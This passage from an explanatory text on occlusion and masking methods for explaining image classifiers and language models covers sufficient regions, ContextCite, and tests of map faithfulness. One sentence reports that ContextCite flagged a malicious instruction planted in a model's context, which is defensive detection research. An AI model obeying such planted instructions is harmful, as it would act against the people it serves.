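The number of separate regions is less certain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 explanations per image that share no patches, and conclude that there are roughly two. But in their breakdown, 79% of images have just one, 15% have two, 2% have three and 1% have four, which gives an average of about 1.2. The breakdown supports the more modest claim that nearly a fifth of the images have at least two separate sufficient regions. If two explanations may share one patch, the proportion rises to at least 31%.

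These shares depend on the method. A search that followed 3 candidates instead of 15 found several separate regions in only 13% of images, so a search that followed more than 15 might find more. The main experiment blacked out the hidden patches. When they were blurred instead, the network needed fewer patches, probably because blur adds no false edges, and this could also change the count. Still, for a substantial minority of photographs, a map with one bright region omits other decisive regions.

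In one photograph of a goldfinch, each of three regions was enough on its own for the network to answer "goldfinch" confidently, but two standard heatmaps did not show this. Shitole and colleagues display such results as a graph. It has up to three sufficient regions at the top and, below each one, copies with one patch removed, along with the network's confidence for each copy. Each region at the top is enough on its own, and a steep fall in confidence after removing a patch means that the region is sufficient only as a whole. For a seashore photograph that the network called "shopping cart", a fence together with its reflection in the water gave over 83% confidence, while the fence alone gave 52% and the reflection alone was not enough.

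In a test of whether the graphs help people, 60 engineering students saw two partly hidden versions of an image and predicted which one the network would score higher. With a graph, the students got 8.6 out of 10 questions right. With heatmaps from Grad-CAM or from a mask-learning method called I-GOS, they got 5.3 and 5.4, hardly better than the 5 expected from guessing. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) adds that students did slightly worse with the heatmaps than with no explanation, though the difference was not significant. The graphs have an advantage in this task because they print the network's confidence for several partly hidden versions of the same image. The students also took longer to read them. Still, the single heatmaps did not help students answer a question that people tend to assume an occlusion map answers.

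### Removing sentences from a language model's context

The same design works for text. A language model often answers a question from a context, such as a news article found by a search tool, and we may want to know which sentences led to the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish this from asking which sentences support the answer. If the model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, that sentence caused the claim even though nothing in the context supports it.

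ContextCite removes random sets of sentences and fits a linear model to the results:

1. Split the context into *d* sentences and let the language model write its answer.
2. Draw a random list *v* of ones and zeros, one for each sentence, and delete the sentences with a zero.
3. Calculate the probability *p* that the model would give the same answer with the shortened context, and convert it to *y* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
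4. Repeat this *n* times.
5. Choose a constant *b* and weights *w* that minimise Σ_i (*y*_i − *b* − *w*·*v*_i)² + *λ* Σ_j |*w*_j|.

The weights are the scores of the sentences. Deleting a sentence leaves no gap to fill, although the shortened text may read oddly. The penalty on the weights, a technique called LASSO, pushes most of them to exactly zero, which keeps the computation small. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and Cohen-Wang and colleagues used only 32 shortened versions. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, but here only two sentences mattered much, and the penalty favours solutions with few nonzero weights.

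They tested ContextCite with two small language models on answering questions about Wikipedia articles, answering questions that require combining several documents, and summarising news. With 32 runs, it matched or beat the alternatives, which included removing each sentence in turn and adding up the model's attention weights. ContextCite could also help detect a malicious instruction planted in the context, which it ranked as the most influential sentence in more than 95% of cases. This test was favourable to the method because nothing else in the context would have produced the same answer.

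Answers that the model could have reached in several ways are harder to explain. If we fit straight lines to the scores of the two toy photographs, each region gets a weight of ½ in both, as with Shapley values. Only the constant differs, ¼ for the dogs and −¼ for the wheels, and ContextCite does not return the constant. If *a* and *b* were two sentences instead, their weights would be the same whether each contained the complete answer or only half of it.

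Recent work has found this problem with realistic questions. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests whether attribution can identify the source that drove a claim when the model could also have relied on its memory. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ContextCite with 64 shortened contexts reached 0.507 for one model, and removing one passage at a time reached 0.541. The paper attributes these low scores to redundancy, because removing the source hardly changes the answer if another passage or the model's memory supplies the same fact. The earlier success was in predicting the effect of deletions, which is a different task from naming the source, so the results are compatible. But many users would expect a citation tool to name the source. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) similarly points out that one score per passage does not distinguish between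 what the model took from the context and what was already in its memory.

*Tokengeist* (2026) applies ContextCite to long conversations, with a median of 77 sentences, and notes that 64 runs are too few to determine a weight for every sentence. The Antarctica example shows that this need not matter when only a few sentences count, but nobody knows in advance when this is true. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are enough to estimate the effect of removing each passage on its own. Using fewer runs would make the calculation faster, but the correct value for redundant passages would still be close to zero.

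*SPEX* (2025) fits interactions as well as separate effects. One of its examples is "Her acting never fails to impress". Hiding "never" turns the praise into a complaint, but also hiding "fails" restores most of the praise, so no list of separate word scores can describe both results. SPEX uses a Fourier transform over masks to write the score as a sum of terms, one for each possible set of words. With two regions and the usual scaling, the term for the pair is a quarter of the interaction *I*, or −¼ for the dogs and +¼ for the wheels. A text of 256 words has 32,640 pairs and vastly more sets of three or more words, so the method relies on nearly all the terms being close to zero and on the important ones involving few words. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a successor that needs less computation, reports that about 200 terms are often enough for judging the sentiment of a text and for captioning images.

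Heavy redundancy is a problem even for methods that include interactions. If ten passages each contain the answer and a random mask hides each passage independently with probability ½, all ten will be hidden in only about one run in a thousand. In nearly all the other runs the answer does not change, so the passages look irrelevant. In the Fourier sum, the dependence on them is spread over 1,023 terms, each about a thousandth of the full score, and a sparse fit discards terms that small. Someone who suspects such duplicates can check with far fewer runs by grouping the passages that state the same fact and hiding the whole group at once.

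## Testing whether the map is faithful to the network

A map is faithful if it matches what the network's output depends on. In a photograph of a dog, that could be the dog, the lawn or a watermark in the corner. An occlusion map, a RISE map and a gradient map of the same photograph can look quite different. The one that looks most sensible is usually the one with a neat bright patch over the dog, but it may not be faithful, because the patch may only show where the dog is.

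Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, note that a person and a network can reach the same answer for different reasons, so a map that matches human judgement is plausible but not necessarily faithful. In pathology, Innani and colleagues ask separately whether changing the highlighted region changes the prediction and whether a pathologist can make medical sense of it. A map that highlights the edge of a microscope slide makes no medical sense, but it would be correct if the network had learned to rely on slide edges, and a hospital would want to know about that reliance.

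A map can look convincing even if it was made without the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, over several photographs. The results looked very similar to maps from some well-known explanation methods. We therefore need tests that don't depend on how the map looks, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least work.

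### Repeating the map with other settings

We can make the map again with a different patch size or filling and see what changes. An ordinary occlusion map is always the same for the same network and settings. A RISE map depends on which random masks the computer drew, so we should also repeat it with another random seed and treat speckles that move between runs as noise.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two maps agree on the order of the regions. It is 1 if the order is the same, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* regions without ties,

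*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*³ − *n*),

where *d* is the difference between a region's two ranks. If two maps of four regions disagree only about which region comes first and which second, *ρ* is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

A low correlation between maps made with two different fillings shows that the result depends on the filling, but not which map to drop, since different fillings can measure different things. A high correlation doesn't prove that the maps are faithful to the network. An edge detector gives the same picture every time, and it doesn't use the network at all. In the photograph of two dogs, either dog is enough for the answer, so both stay dark with every filling and at every patch size too small to cover them together.

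### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with a sliding window in two tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion hides the regions from brightest to darkest on the map, and insertion reveals them in the same order. They proposed these tests because a human judge cannot tell whether a highlighted region caused the network's decision.

Suppose we cut a photograph into four regions. Map A ranks them head, body, lawn, sky, and map B ranks them lawn, head, body, sky. Hiding them in these orders gives the following scores for "dog":

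| Regions hidden | Order from map A | Order from map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

To get the area under each curve, we add up the scores, counting the first and last at half their value, and divide by the number of steps. The area for map A is (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0)/4, or about 0.29, and the area for map B is about 0.41. A smaller area is better for deletion, so map A does better on this test. For insertion, a larger area is better. If insertion in map A's order gives scores of 0, 0.50, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90, the area is about 0.63.

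Both tests use only the order of the regions, so a map with badly wrong values can get a perfect score. They can show that one map does better than another, but no particular area under the curve shows that a map is faithful. Redundancy also distorts the curves. Zhou and colleagues note that if either of two features is enough for the prediction, whichever is hidden first appears useless.

The test is also biased toward occlusion maps, because its first step repeats the measurement that produced them. In the example, hiding the head lowers the score by 0.50, which is the value *R* that an occlusion map with the same regions and filling would give the head. No other method can lower the score more in the first step. The order of later steps can still be wrong, because an occlusion map doesn't measure the effect of hiding regions together.

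This is a problem when *R* measures something other than the loss of the region's content. For example, a network may respond to a grey patch in the sky as it would to a kite, which lowers the "dog" score. The occlusion map will then be bright at the sky, and a deletion test with grey patches will seem to confirm that the sky matters, because the test contains the same error as the map. Using a different filling for the test, as Fong and Vedaldi did with their simplified masks, helps to catch this error. Testing learned masks by deletion is even more circular, because a search has optimised them to lower the score.

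The outcome also depends on how coarse the map is. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) introduces another method based on masks and reports that, as the grid became finer, the method's insertion area worsened from 0.402 to 0.340 while its deletion area improved from 0.097 to 0.090. Maps that mark a few places sharply do better on deletion, and maps that spread out do better on insertion. The paper argues for deletion because that test begins near the real photograph, whereas insertion begins with a black image.

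In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), the insertion and deletion tests ranked RISE and integrated gradients in opposite orders on the same maps. Reporting only one test would therefore determine which method appeared better. On 100 ImageNet photographs, RISE had the better average insertion area (0.50 against 0.27, where higher is better), but integrated gradients had the better deletion area (0.029 against 0.044, where lower is better).

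### Randomising the weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains what a network has learned should change when we randomise its weights. Adebayo and colleagues turned this into a test:

1. Make the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers and make the map again.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until every layer is random.
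4. Compare each new map with the original, by eye and by rank correlation.

On Inception v3, a large image classifier, this took 17 stages. They also ran a version that randomised the training data instead, by shuffling the labels of the training images. They trained a new network until it got more than 95% of these labels right, which it could do only by memorising. On new images it did no better than guessing. A map that looks the same for this network and for one trained on the correct labels can't show how images relate to their labels.

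Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient map that sets negative slopes to zero on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, as did those of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods most resembled the output of the edge detector.

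With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several stages of randomization, although the signed values stopped correlating with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. When the reference is black, the method multiplies slopes by pixel values, so the shapes in the picture show through whatever the slopes are, and a viewer could easily mistake such a map for a real explanation.

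Adebayo and colleagues did not test occlusion, but it should pass their test almost automatically. An occlusion map is made entirely of differences between the network's outputs, and randomising the weights changes those outputs. Passing would therefore tell us very little about whether the patch size was suitable or the filling misleading. Even a map distorted by the grey patch that looks like a kite would pass, because a network with random weights has not learned to recognise kites. The test can be easy to pass. Every method compared in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) passed when all the weights of a small network were random.

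The test can still be useful for occlusion. Covering a bright object with grey greatly changes many pixel values, which could change even a random network's output more than covering a dull background does. If the random network's map resembles the original, some of the original's pattern probably comes from the picture and the filling.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that a method can fail the test on one task and pass it on another. On images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backprop passed. Its map highlighted the right object and looked clearly different from the map for a random network. Perhaps the maps in the original test changed so little because each picture had one main object, which a random network's map would also outline.

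### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues call their retraining test, in which SmoothGrad did badly, ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

They use a small experiment to show why they think retraining is necessary. They made data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and removed the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so this ranking would have scored well in a deletion test. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone.

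The full experiment compared 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image collections. It required 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks for each variant. The original ImageNet network was right 76.7% of the time. After removing the 90% of pixels that each ranking put first, retrained networks had these accuracies (lower is better):

| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
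| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradient map | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% |

Even the edge detector, which does not use the network at all, did slightly better than the gradient map.

One objection is that the retrained network is not the one that produced the map. Hooker and colleagues answer that a steep drop in accuracy is still good evidence, because if removing inputs hurts a new network, those inputs were very likely informative to the original as well. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the original didn't use the inputs or other inputs contain the same information. To detect such redundancy, they measure accuracy at several levels of removal, since it may fall suddenly once all the inputs that share the information are gone.

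This answer doesn't cover every case. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the original network uses only feature *x*₁ but *x*₂ would serve equally well, the retrained network can switch to *x*₂ without losing accuracy, so a map that faithfully marks *x*₁ looks worthless.

### Closing the hole without retraining

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured how much a network can learn from the shape of the removed area alone, such as the dog-shaped hole mentioned earlier. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network that received only the black-and-white masks reached almost 80% accuracy for one explanation method, compared with about 85% with the full photographs.

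To make the missing pixels harder to detect, the method fills each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four that share a side have a weight of 1/6 each, and the four at the corners have a weight of 1/12 each. Where neighbours are missing too, the method solves for all the missing values together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the filled areas by their smoothness.

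They used this filling to compare eight gradient-based methods in two tests, one removing the most important pixels first and the other the least important first. A good method should do well in both. The two tests' rankings of the methods were essentially uncorrelated (−0.01) with the average colour as filling, but had a correlation of 0.61 with the new filling.

Retraining also made much less difference. The rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and 0.94 when the least important were. When the removed pixels were filled with the average colour, the correlations had been 0.15 and 0.09. Rong and colleagues therefore leave out retraining and call the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 with ROAR.

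ROAD tests the original network, so it avoids the objection about testing a new one. However, it is still a deletion test, though with a better filling, so it measures faithfulness only as well as that filling imitates the absence of a region. Averages of neighbouring pixels can continue a sky or a wall, but across a large hole they probably produce something like a blur. Agreement between two versions of a test also does not prove that either is correct.

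Smooth maps have an unfair advantage in both ROAR and ROAD. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023, revised 2026) removed 90% of each picture in a collection of bird photographs, without using any explanation. Retrained networks were right 62% of the time when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 5% of the time when they formed one random rectangle. By the standard of ROAR, the rectangle is an excellent explanation, although neither choice of pixels contains any information about a network.

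They then blurred ordinary maps slightly. Blurring uses neither the network nor the photograph, so it cannot add information about what the network does. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, though many of the differences were small. Across methods, the maps' smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. This casts some doubt on the success of VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad, since Hooker and colleagues observed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the picture.

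None of these experiments with ROAR and ROAD included patch-by-patch occlusion, but occlusion maps are smooth and blocky because of how we make them, so they would probably benefit in these tests. The closest evidence comes from *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), which ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including extremal perturbations. Extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM came out slightly ahead of the paper's own method. The paper suggests that smoothness may be the reason, and reports that smoothing its own maps closed the gap.

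Scattered random pixels are too easy a comparison for an occlusion map. Random blocks of the same size, or the occlusion map of a different photograph, would be better because they have the same texture as the map but no information about the picture.

### Planting a cue

None of the tests so far can compare the map with what the network really uses, because nobody knows what that is. We can address this by training a network on images with a planted cue. Adding a watermark to every photograph of one class isn't enough, since the network could ignore it and recognise the class as before. Zhou and colleagues say that earlier tests of this kind have this flaw, including the benchmark in Yang's (2019) *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They retrained a network on the data from another such test, in which the network was supposed to rely on the background, and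 found that it could reach high accuracy from the foreground alone.

Their solution is to make everything except the cue useless:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and give each photograph a new label at random, so that the bird no longer predicts the label.
2. Add a cue, such as a watermark or a change in brightness, to the photographs with one of the new labels.
3. Train a network and keep it only if it is more than 95% accurate on new photographs. Without the cue it could expect only 50%.
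4. Make a map and calculate how much of its total brightness lies in the area of the cue.

A faithful map should put nearly all its brightness where the watermark appears. In photographs without a watermark, nearly all the brightness should still fall where it would have been, because the network can use its absence as evidence for the other label.

They trained 100 networks, of which 70 were accurate enough, and tested gradient maps, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. None consistently put all the brightness on the cue. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% there, but the cue covered 40% of the picture on average, so a map with random values would have put about 40% there. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to infer a network's reasons from a map. Still, a share of 69% may be enough to draw a person's attention to a watermark, so the test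 is stricter than some uses require.

In practice, people would most like to find cues that they don't suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) wanted to know whether maps would reveal such cues. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, they describe an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the picture.

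Researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They planted a cue in the images of one class, either a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as affected if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the cue, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class. They then compared the maps that four gradient-based methods produced for affected and normal networks.

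When the cue was known and present in the image, the maps showed the tag and the stripes but were less reliable for the blurred background. On images without the cue, the maps from affected and normal networks were too similar to reveal the problem reliably. Some maps also highlighted the cue when the network did not rely on it.

An occlusion map should give fewer false alarms, because hiding a tag that the network doesn't use changes the score only if the patch covering it has an effect of its own. But the map can't show that the network relies on a cue when the image lacks that cue, as in an X-ray with no tag to hide.

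The same study asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, and others saw another type of explanation or only the predictions. When the researchers didn't warn participants about possible cues, no type of explanation helped them notice the problem. When they were warned, the study found evidence of a benefit only for a method that measures how much the network depends on a user-defined concept, and only for visible cues.

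*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees in part. It compares explanations from affected and normal networks in a different way, and argues that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown cues. Both could be right, since a statistical comparison may pick up differences that a person looking at one map would miss. But that comparison requires a normal network, which the engineer with the knee X-rays doesn't have.

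If we already suspect that the network relies on a particular cue, such as the tag, we may not need a map. We can test this more directly by adding the tag to a few hundred X-rays, or erasing it, and counting how many of the network's answers change.

### When methods disagree about the same input

Few people who use explanation methods run all these tests. More often, they make two maps and find that the maps don't match. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem. Their paper *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the people they interviewed had met it in their daily work. According to Sarpong and Commey, the study compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. For example, two rankings of five regions have a correlation of 0.5 if the first region is swapped with the second and the third with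 the fifth.

Two maps can disagree without either being wrong, because a slope and a drop in score measure different things. Sarpong and Commey go further and say that disagreement is mathematically unavoidable, citing *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). The theorem in that paper concerns methods that are linear and have the completeness property, such as integrated gradients. A method is linear if its values for the sum of two networks are the sums of its values for each network.

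For such methods, two networks can have the same map and still respond in entirely different ways when we change a feature. Increasing a feature with a positive value may not raise the score, and changing a feature with a value of zero may still affect it. Ordinary occlusion is not complete, as the example of the two bicycle wheels showed, so this theorem doesn't apply to it directly. An occlusion value also directly measures how the score responded to one particular change. It is unreliable only for predicting the response to a different change.

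*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree about them. This lets developers control how much the methods disagree. Agreement produced this way is weak evidence of faithfulness, because two maps can agree and both miss a feature that the network uses.

The tests also disagree with one another, so *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) introduces a benchmark, Meta-Rank, that evaluates methods in several settings instead of one. When two maps disagree about a single region, a simpler check is often available. If a gradient map is bright at a dog's collar but the occlusion map is dark there, we can hide the collar with two or three different fillings, then hide the head, then both. If hiding both lowers the score much more than hiding the head alone, the collar can partly replace the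 head as evidence, and the occlusion map was dark at the collar because the head was still visible.

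## Moving from one map to the network's typical behaviour

Even an occlusion map that passes every test of faithfulness may describe a neural network's behaviour on only one photograph, because the network can depend on different things in different images. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe a network that recognises ships mainly by the wheelhouse in some photographs and by the sails or the bow in others. Someone who saw only the map of a sailing boat might conclude that the network recognises ships by their sails, which would be wrong for many other ships.

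The photograph or its class may also be unusual. A network might need a dog's face to tell two similar breeds apart but only blue sky to label an image "aeroplane", so maps of dogs would be little help in understanding how it labels aeroplanes.

Published maps are often hand-picked examples. Li, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Siamese neural networks for continuous disease severity evaluation and change detection*, used 4,861 photographs of retinas and 10,012 knee X-rays to build networks that measure how severe a disease is and how it changes. Their figures include a few occlusion maps, which they accurately call illustrative examples. Their main results don't depend on these maps, but a reader can't tell from them how often the bright area falls on the disease.

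Choosing maps for their looks can make a rare pattern seem normal, even if every map is faithful. Suppose only 20% of a network's maps have a neat bright patch on the object. A researcher who makes 20 maps has a 99% chance of finding at least one such map and a 79% chance of finding at least three, which is enough for a figure.

### How many maps to look at

Drawing the cases at random solves the problem of choice, but a small random sample can still miss a cue. If a cue drives a share *p* of the cases, the probability that *n* random cases contain none of them is

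(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a cue drives 5% of cases, the chance that it appears in none of ten maps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. We need 59 maps for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If a cue drives a small fraction *p* of cases, the number needed is roughly 3/*p*, which is about 300 maps for a cue that drives 1% of cases.

By the same calculation, we can conclude little from a few maps, even if they all agree. If maps of three randomly chosen images all show that the score depended on the object, the network could still depend on something else for up to 63% of images, at the usual 95% confidence level. Zeiler and Fergus displayed maps for three photographs, which don't appear to be a random sample.

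Fifty-nine is also a low estimate, because we assumed that the map reveals the cue whenever the network uses it. If redundancy or a poor patch size hides the cue in half of those cases, we need 119 maps. A viewer may also dismiss a single odd map as noise. For a 95% chance of seeing the cue in at least three maps, we need 124 maps, even if the cue is visible every time the network uses it.

The cases must also be independent. Sixty frames from one video are closer to one case than to sixty, and several scans of one patient have the same problem.

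It helps to sample each class separately. In the collection that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied, about a fifth of the horse photographs contained a tag naming the picture's source, and one classifier used it to recognise horses. A random sample of 14 horse photographs has a 95% chance of including at least one with the tag. If horses made up 5% of a collection and we sampled from all of it, only 1% of the photographs would be tagged horses, and we would need a sample of 299 for the same chance. It also helps to sample the network's mistakes separately, because a good network makes few of them.

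### What an average map hides

Averaging a hundred maps can produce a map that fits none of the cases. Suppose hiding region A lowers a network's score by 4 in half of the cases, and hiding region B lowers it by 4 in the other half. The average map shows a drop of 2 for each region, as it could for a different network that depends moderately on both regions in every case.

| | Drop at region A | Drop at region B |
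|---|---|---|
| Network 1, half of the cases | 4 | 0 |
| Network 1, the other half | 0 | 4 |
| Network 1, average | 2 | 2 |
| Network 2, every case | 2 | 2 |

The average maps are identical, but the networks would fail in different situations. If something covers region A, the first network loses all its evidence in half the cases and none in the rest, while the second always loses some.

A map of the standard deviation distinguishes the first two networks, since it gives 2 at both regions for the first and 0 for the second. But it doesn't show which regions matter together. A third network that needs both regions in half of the cases and neither in the rest would have the same average and standard deviation as the first. To tell those two apart, we have to plot the drops at A against the drops at B. Averaging can also cancel opposite effects. If a region raises the score by 3 in half of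 the cases and lowers it by 3 in the rest, its average effect is zero.

Averaging maps of ordinary photographs has another problem, which is that the same position can contain different things in different images. When Lapuschkin and colleagues averaged the ship maps, the centre of the image was brightest, mostly because photographers tend to put ships there. Averaging makes more sense for brain scans, because software first aligns every brain to a common template, so a given position corresponds to roughly the same part of the brain in everyone.

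In *Challenges for cognitive decoding using deep learning methods*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2021) review networks that infer from brain activity what a person is doing. They object that many studies simply average the networks' explanations or analyse them with standard linear models. Deep networks are used because they can learn nonlinear relationships, which a linear summary of their explanations may miss. Thomas and colleagues recommend methods that look for patterns in the maps without assuming a particular pattern in advance.

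*Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies* (Chattopadhyay, Kush and colleagues, July 2026) illustrates what an average map can and can't tell us. The researchers used brain scans from 950 people whose brains pathologists had examined after death, and trained networks to predict from a scan whether each of six kinds of damage was present. To make the occlusion maps, they divided each scan into cubes of 3 by 3 by 3 voxels and set one cube at a time to zero, which takes about 32,000 runs per person. They then averaged the maps of 100 people from the test set, separately for positive and negative predictions, and did the same with several other explanation methods.

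Some results fit what doctors know. Two of the methods, SmoothGrad and layer-wise relevance propagation, gave maps for tau, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease, that were bright in the temporal lobes. The researchers also found the strongest link between tau and tissue loss there. But the methods mostly disagreed about which regions mattered, and some maps were bright in unexpected places such as the brain stem. Many maps were also strongly one-sided, although none of these diseases generally affects one side of the brain more than the other.

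Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest that occlusion may be responsible, because the cube covers a region on one side while the matching region on the other side stays visible. The network could then be responding to a difference between the two sides, which tends to grow with age and more so with dementia. This can't be the whole explanation, since SmoothGrad, which hides no part of the scan, also gave one-sided maps for every kind of damage. Perhaps the two sides contain much the same information and the network happened to learn from one of them. Hiding both sides at once, or feeding the network mirror images of the scans, would help to decide between these explanations.

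The average map is still one-sided, so the one-sidedness probably reflects something the network does repeatedly. If half of the individual maps had been bright on the left and half on the right, the average would have looked symmetrical and hidden the one-sidedness of each map. Averaging can also hide rare cues. A cue that matters for 5% of people will almost certainly matter for someone in a random sample of 100, but it appears in the average map at a twentieth of its strength.

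It also helps to check how well a network works before interpreting its maps. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the network that used only scans scored 0.721 for amyloid, another Alzheimer's protein, but 0.556 for hippocampal sclerosis and 0.541 for Lewy bodies. The network could barely detect hippocampal sclerosis, even though its maps for that disease emphasised the hippocampus, among other regions, as one would hope.

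### Sorting maps into groups

Instead of averaging all the maps, we can sort them into groups of similar maps and look at each group separately. Lapuschkin and colleagues call their version Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy:

1. Make a map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Link each map to the ones most like it, and look for groups with many links inside and few between them. This is called spectral clustering.
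4. Use the eigenvalues from that calculation to judge how many groups there are. A large jump from one eigenvalue to the next is a sign of well-separated groups.
5. Look at some maps and photographs from each group and work out what they have in common.

The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the layers and divides it among the pixels. The sorting works on any kind of map, including occlusion maps, which are made differently.

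They applied SpRAy to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other was an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors. The Fisher vector classifier's maps for the horse category fell into four groups. Maps in the first group were bright on a horse and rider, and those in the second were bright on wooden hurdles and other parts of a riding scene. Maps in the other two groups were bright on the source tag, one group in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

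Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse photographs, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" answer but hardly changed the deep network's. Pasting the tag into a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Both classifiers did well on the standard test photographs, so their accuracy did not reveal that one of them relied on the tag. The paper compares the Fisher vector classifier to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

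The tag is visible in individual maps, so it doesn't show that sorting the maps is necessary. A finding about the deep network is better evidence. Its "aeroplane" maps fell into clearly separate groups, and the maps in one group were bright along the borders of the image. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software had padded the photographs at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had not noticed the bright borders when they earlier looked through maps for all 20 classes by eye. When they changed the padding method, the network's output changed strongly.

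Software for this kind of analysis is now easier to get. In *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) argue that inspecting maps one at a time takes too much work for a large dataset, and they describe three free programs that work together. Zennit makes the maps, CoRelAy sorts them into groups, and ViRelAy displays the groups in a web browser next to the original images. CoRelAy also stores intermediate results, so a user can change one setting without repeating the whole calculation.

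Zennit is mainly built for LRP but can also make occlusion maps, which take much more computation. With a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 16, occlusion maps for 10,000 photographs take about 1.7 million runs of the network, while LRP needs one forward and one backward pass for each photograph. A random sample of a few hundred occlusion maps per class is a reasonable compromise.

Sorting can also miss cues or group them misleadingly. The tag ended up in two groups because it is in different places in upright and wide pictures, which suggests that the method groups maps by where they are bright, not by what is there. Maps of different cues may also end up together if they are bright in the same place, as when a network recognises some horses by the outline of the body and others by the texture of the coat. A tiny cue can disappear when the maps are shrunk, and a cue that appears in five maps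 out of a hundred may be too rare to form a group.

Sorting the maps into groups also can't recover anything that the individual maps leave out. Redundant regions that are dark in every map stay dark in every group. If the network classifies a grey patch in the sky as a kite, the photographs with a lot of sky could form a neat group based entirely on that error. No sample of maps can show how the network would respond to something that the dataset doesn't contain.

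### From a pattern to a tested claim: Atari agents

Once a pattern has appeared in many maps, researchers have to interpret it. Research on networks that play video games shows how much can go wrong at this step. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) trained these networks, called agents, on old Atari games. An agent receives the screen image and chooses a move. It has one output for each possible move, together called the actor, and another output, called the critic, that estimates future reward.

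To make a map of one frame, they blurred a small round area and compared the logits of the moves before and after. If *z*_a is the logit of move *a* and *z*′_a is its value after blurring, the area gets

*S* = ½ Σ_a (*z*_a − *z*′_a)².

They did this at every fifth pixel in each direction, or 256 positions on an 80 by 80 pixel frame, and made a similar map for the critic. Because the changes are squared, the map shows how much the blur changed the agent's preferences but not which move it came to favour more.

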